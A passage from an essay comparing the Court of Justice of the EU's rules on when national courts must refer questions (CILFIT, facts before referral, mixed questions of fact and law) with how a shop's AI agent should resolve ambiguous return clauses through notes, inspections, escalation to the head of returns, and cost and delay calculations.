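The CJEU ruled that the court must explain, specifically and concretely, why one of the three exceptions applies. The explanation can generally be brief if the question is irrelevant, and citing an earlier ruling that answered the same question may be enough. A court that considers the answer obvious usually has to explain more.

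A shop could require the same of its agent. For a sealed machine, the agent would record that every listed reading allowed the return. For a machine covered by a note, it would cite the note. If it relied on the clause being clear, it would have to explain why a person who wanted the opposite outcome would still agree. Staff could then focus their checks on that last group, which would include the cases where the model had overlooked a second reading. A model may write a plausible reason after it has decided, so the record helps a reviewer find the decision but doesn't establish that it was right.

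#### Facts before a referral

The CJEU also wants the facts first. Its *Recommendations to national courts and tribunals* (2016) advise a court to refer a question once it can describe the facts and the legal issues in enough detail to get a useful answer. The CJEU has since replaced that text, but training slides by Düsterhaus (2025) repeat the advice.

A premature or irrelevant referral would waste time and effort. The CJEU's proceedings of all kinds took an average of 16.7 months in 2025, down from 17.7 the year before, according to its *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). Passalacqua and Costamagna describe referral as burdensome and time-consuming in *The law and facts of the preliminary reference procedure*, and observe that national courts tend to save it for cases where an answer could make a real difference.

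The comparison is limited because the CJEU does not answer general or hypothetical questions, while the head of returns can settle a doubt about the clause before any case depends on it.

### Mixed questions

The fifth step of the procedure assumes that someone can report a fact without interpreting the rule, which is sometimes impossible. If the warehouse examines the espresso machine and reports "light signs of use", the inspector has both described the machine and partly applied the clause to it. HMRC and its critics disagreed about the same boundary between fact and interpretation when they argued over whether certain activities constitute a business.

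The parties in CILFIT also disagreed about what counted as a question of interpretation. The importers argued that doubts about applying the law are mostly doubts about its interpretation, so a court has to look beyond how the parties frame the question. The ministry described the position of wool as a matter of "factual circumstances". The CJEU did not settle the point. Its 1982 judgment refers to cases where the correct application of the law is obvious, while its 2021 press release refers to cases where the correct interpretation is obvious.

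An agent can partly separate fact from meaning in a mixed question by asking for plainer observations. Instead of "light signs of use", the inspector could report limescale in the tank, a water mark on the tray and no smell of coffee, with photographs. The head of returns can then decide whether such a machine counts as used. Some judgement will remain, because the inspector still chooses what to mention and how bad a mark must be to include it.

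For a common product, the shop can replace most of that judgement with examples. The head of returns classifies photographs of 20 returned machines as used or unused. If the next returned machine clearly matches one group, the inspector classifies it the same way, much as Gardner's program compared new facts with stored clear cases. If it falls between the groups, the inspector sends photographs of it to the head of returns.

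Before ordering a £20 inspection, the agent should work out whether any description the inspector could give would make the readings agree. If the most likely report is "light signs of use", the shop may pay for the inspection and then £8 more for a ruling. In that case, the agent should first ask the head of returns which traces would matter to her, then have the inspector look for those.

Rulings can create mixed questions too. If the head of returns answers "A brief test is fine", the agent has to decide whether three runs are brief. The CJEU interprets the law and leaves the national court to apply it to the case. A manager doesn't have to divide the work so strictly, because she has authority over both the clause and the return. If her first two answers don't settle the case, she should decide the return herself and name the facts she relied on.

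### Several remedies at once

All of these orders save money because the agent checks whether one remedy works before paying for the next. If delay is a problem, the agent can start several remedies at once. A search is so cheap that it can nearly always run while the customer is typing. In the single-gap example, searching and asking at the same time costs £2.80 instead of £2.50, because 30% of customers answer a question that the note would have made unnecessary.

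Escalating before the customer replies saves time but costs more. In the case with a 60% chance of a sealed box, suppose the customer replies in one day and the head of returns in three. Asking the customer first costs £4.20 and takes 2.2 days on average, while sending both questions at once costs £9 and takes 1.8 days. Paying £4.80 more to save 0.4 days makes sense only if a day's delay costs the shop more than £12. If the agent can withdraw the question to the head of returns in time in half of the sealed-box cases, that threshold falls to £6.

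Sending both questions at once makes more sense when the fact is unlikely to settle the case. If there is only a 10% chance that the box is sealed, doing so costs 80p more on average and saves an average of 0.9 days, so it is worthwhile if a day's delay costs more than 89p.

In urgent cases, the harm from delay may also jump suddenly rather than rise steadily. If the café needs a replacement before it opens on Saturday, a ruling on Monday is worth much less than one on Friday. The ratio rule can then put the steps in the wrong order, because it treats the burden of each remedy as fixed. The CJEU has faster procedures for urgent referrals, for example when someone is in custody or when parents dispute the care of young children, but a large number of affected people does not by itself justify the expedited procedure. National courts can still order protective measures while they wait. Similarly,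 a shop can lend the café a machine, which may reduce the harm from delay enough to take the remedies one at a time.

An agent that escalates before it has the facts should make its question conditional: "If the café ran this machine only with water, does it count as used?" If the shop then learns that someone made coffee with it, the ruling doesn't cover the case, and the agent has to go back to its list of readings of "used".
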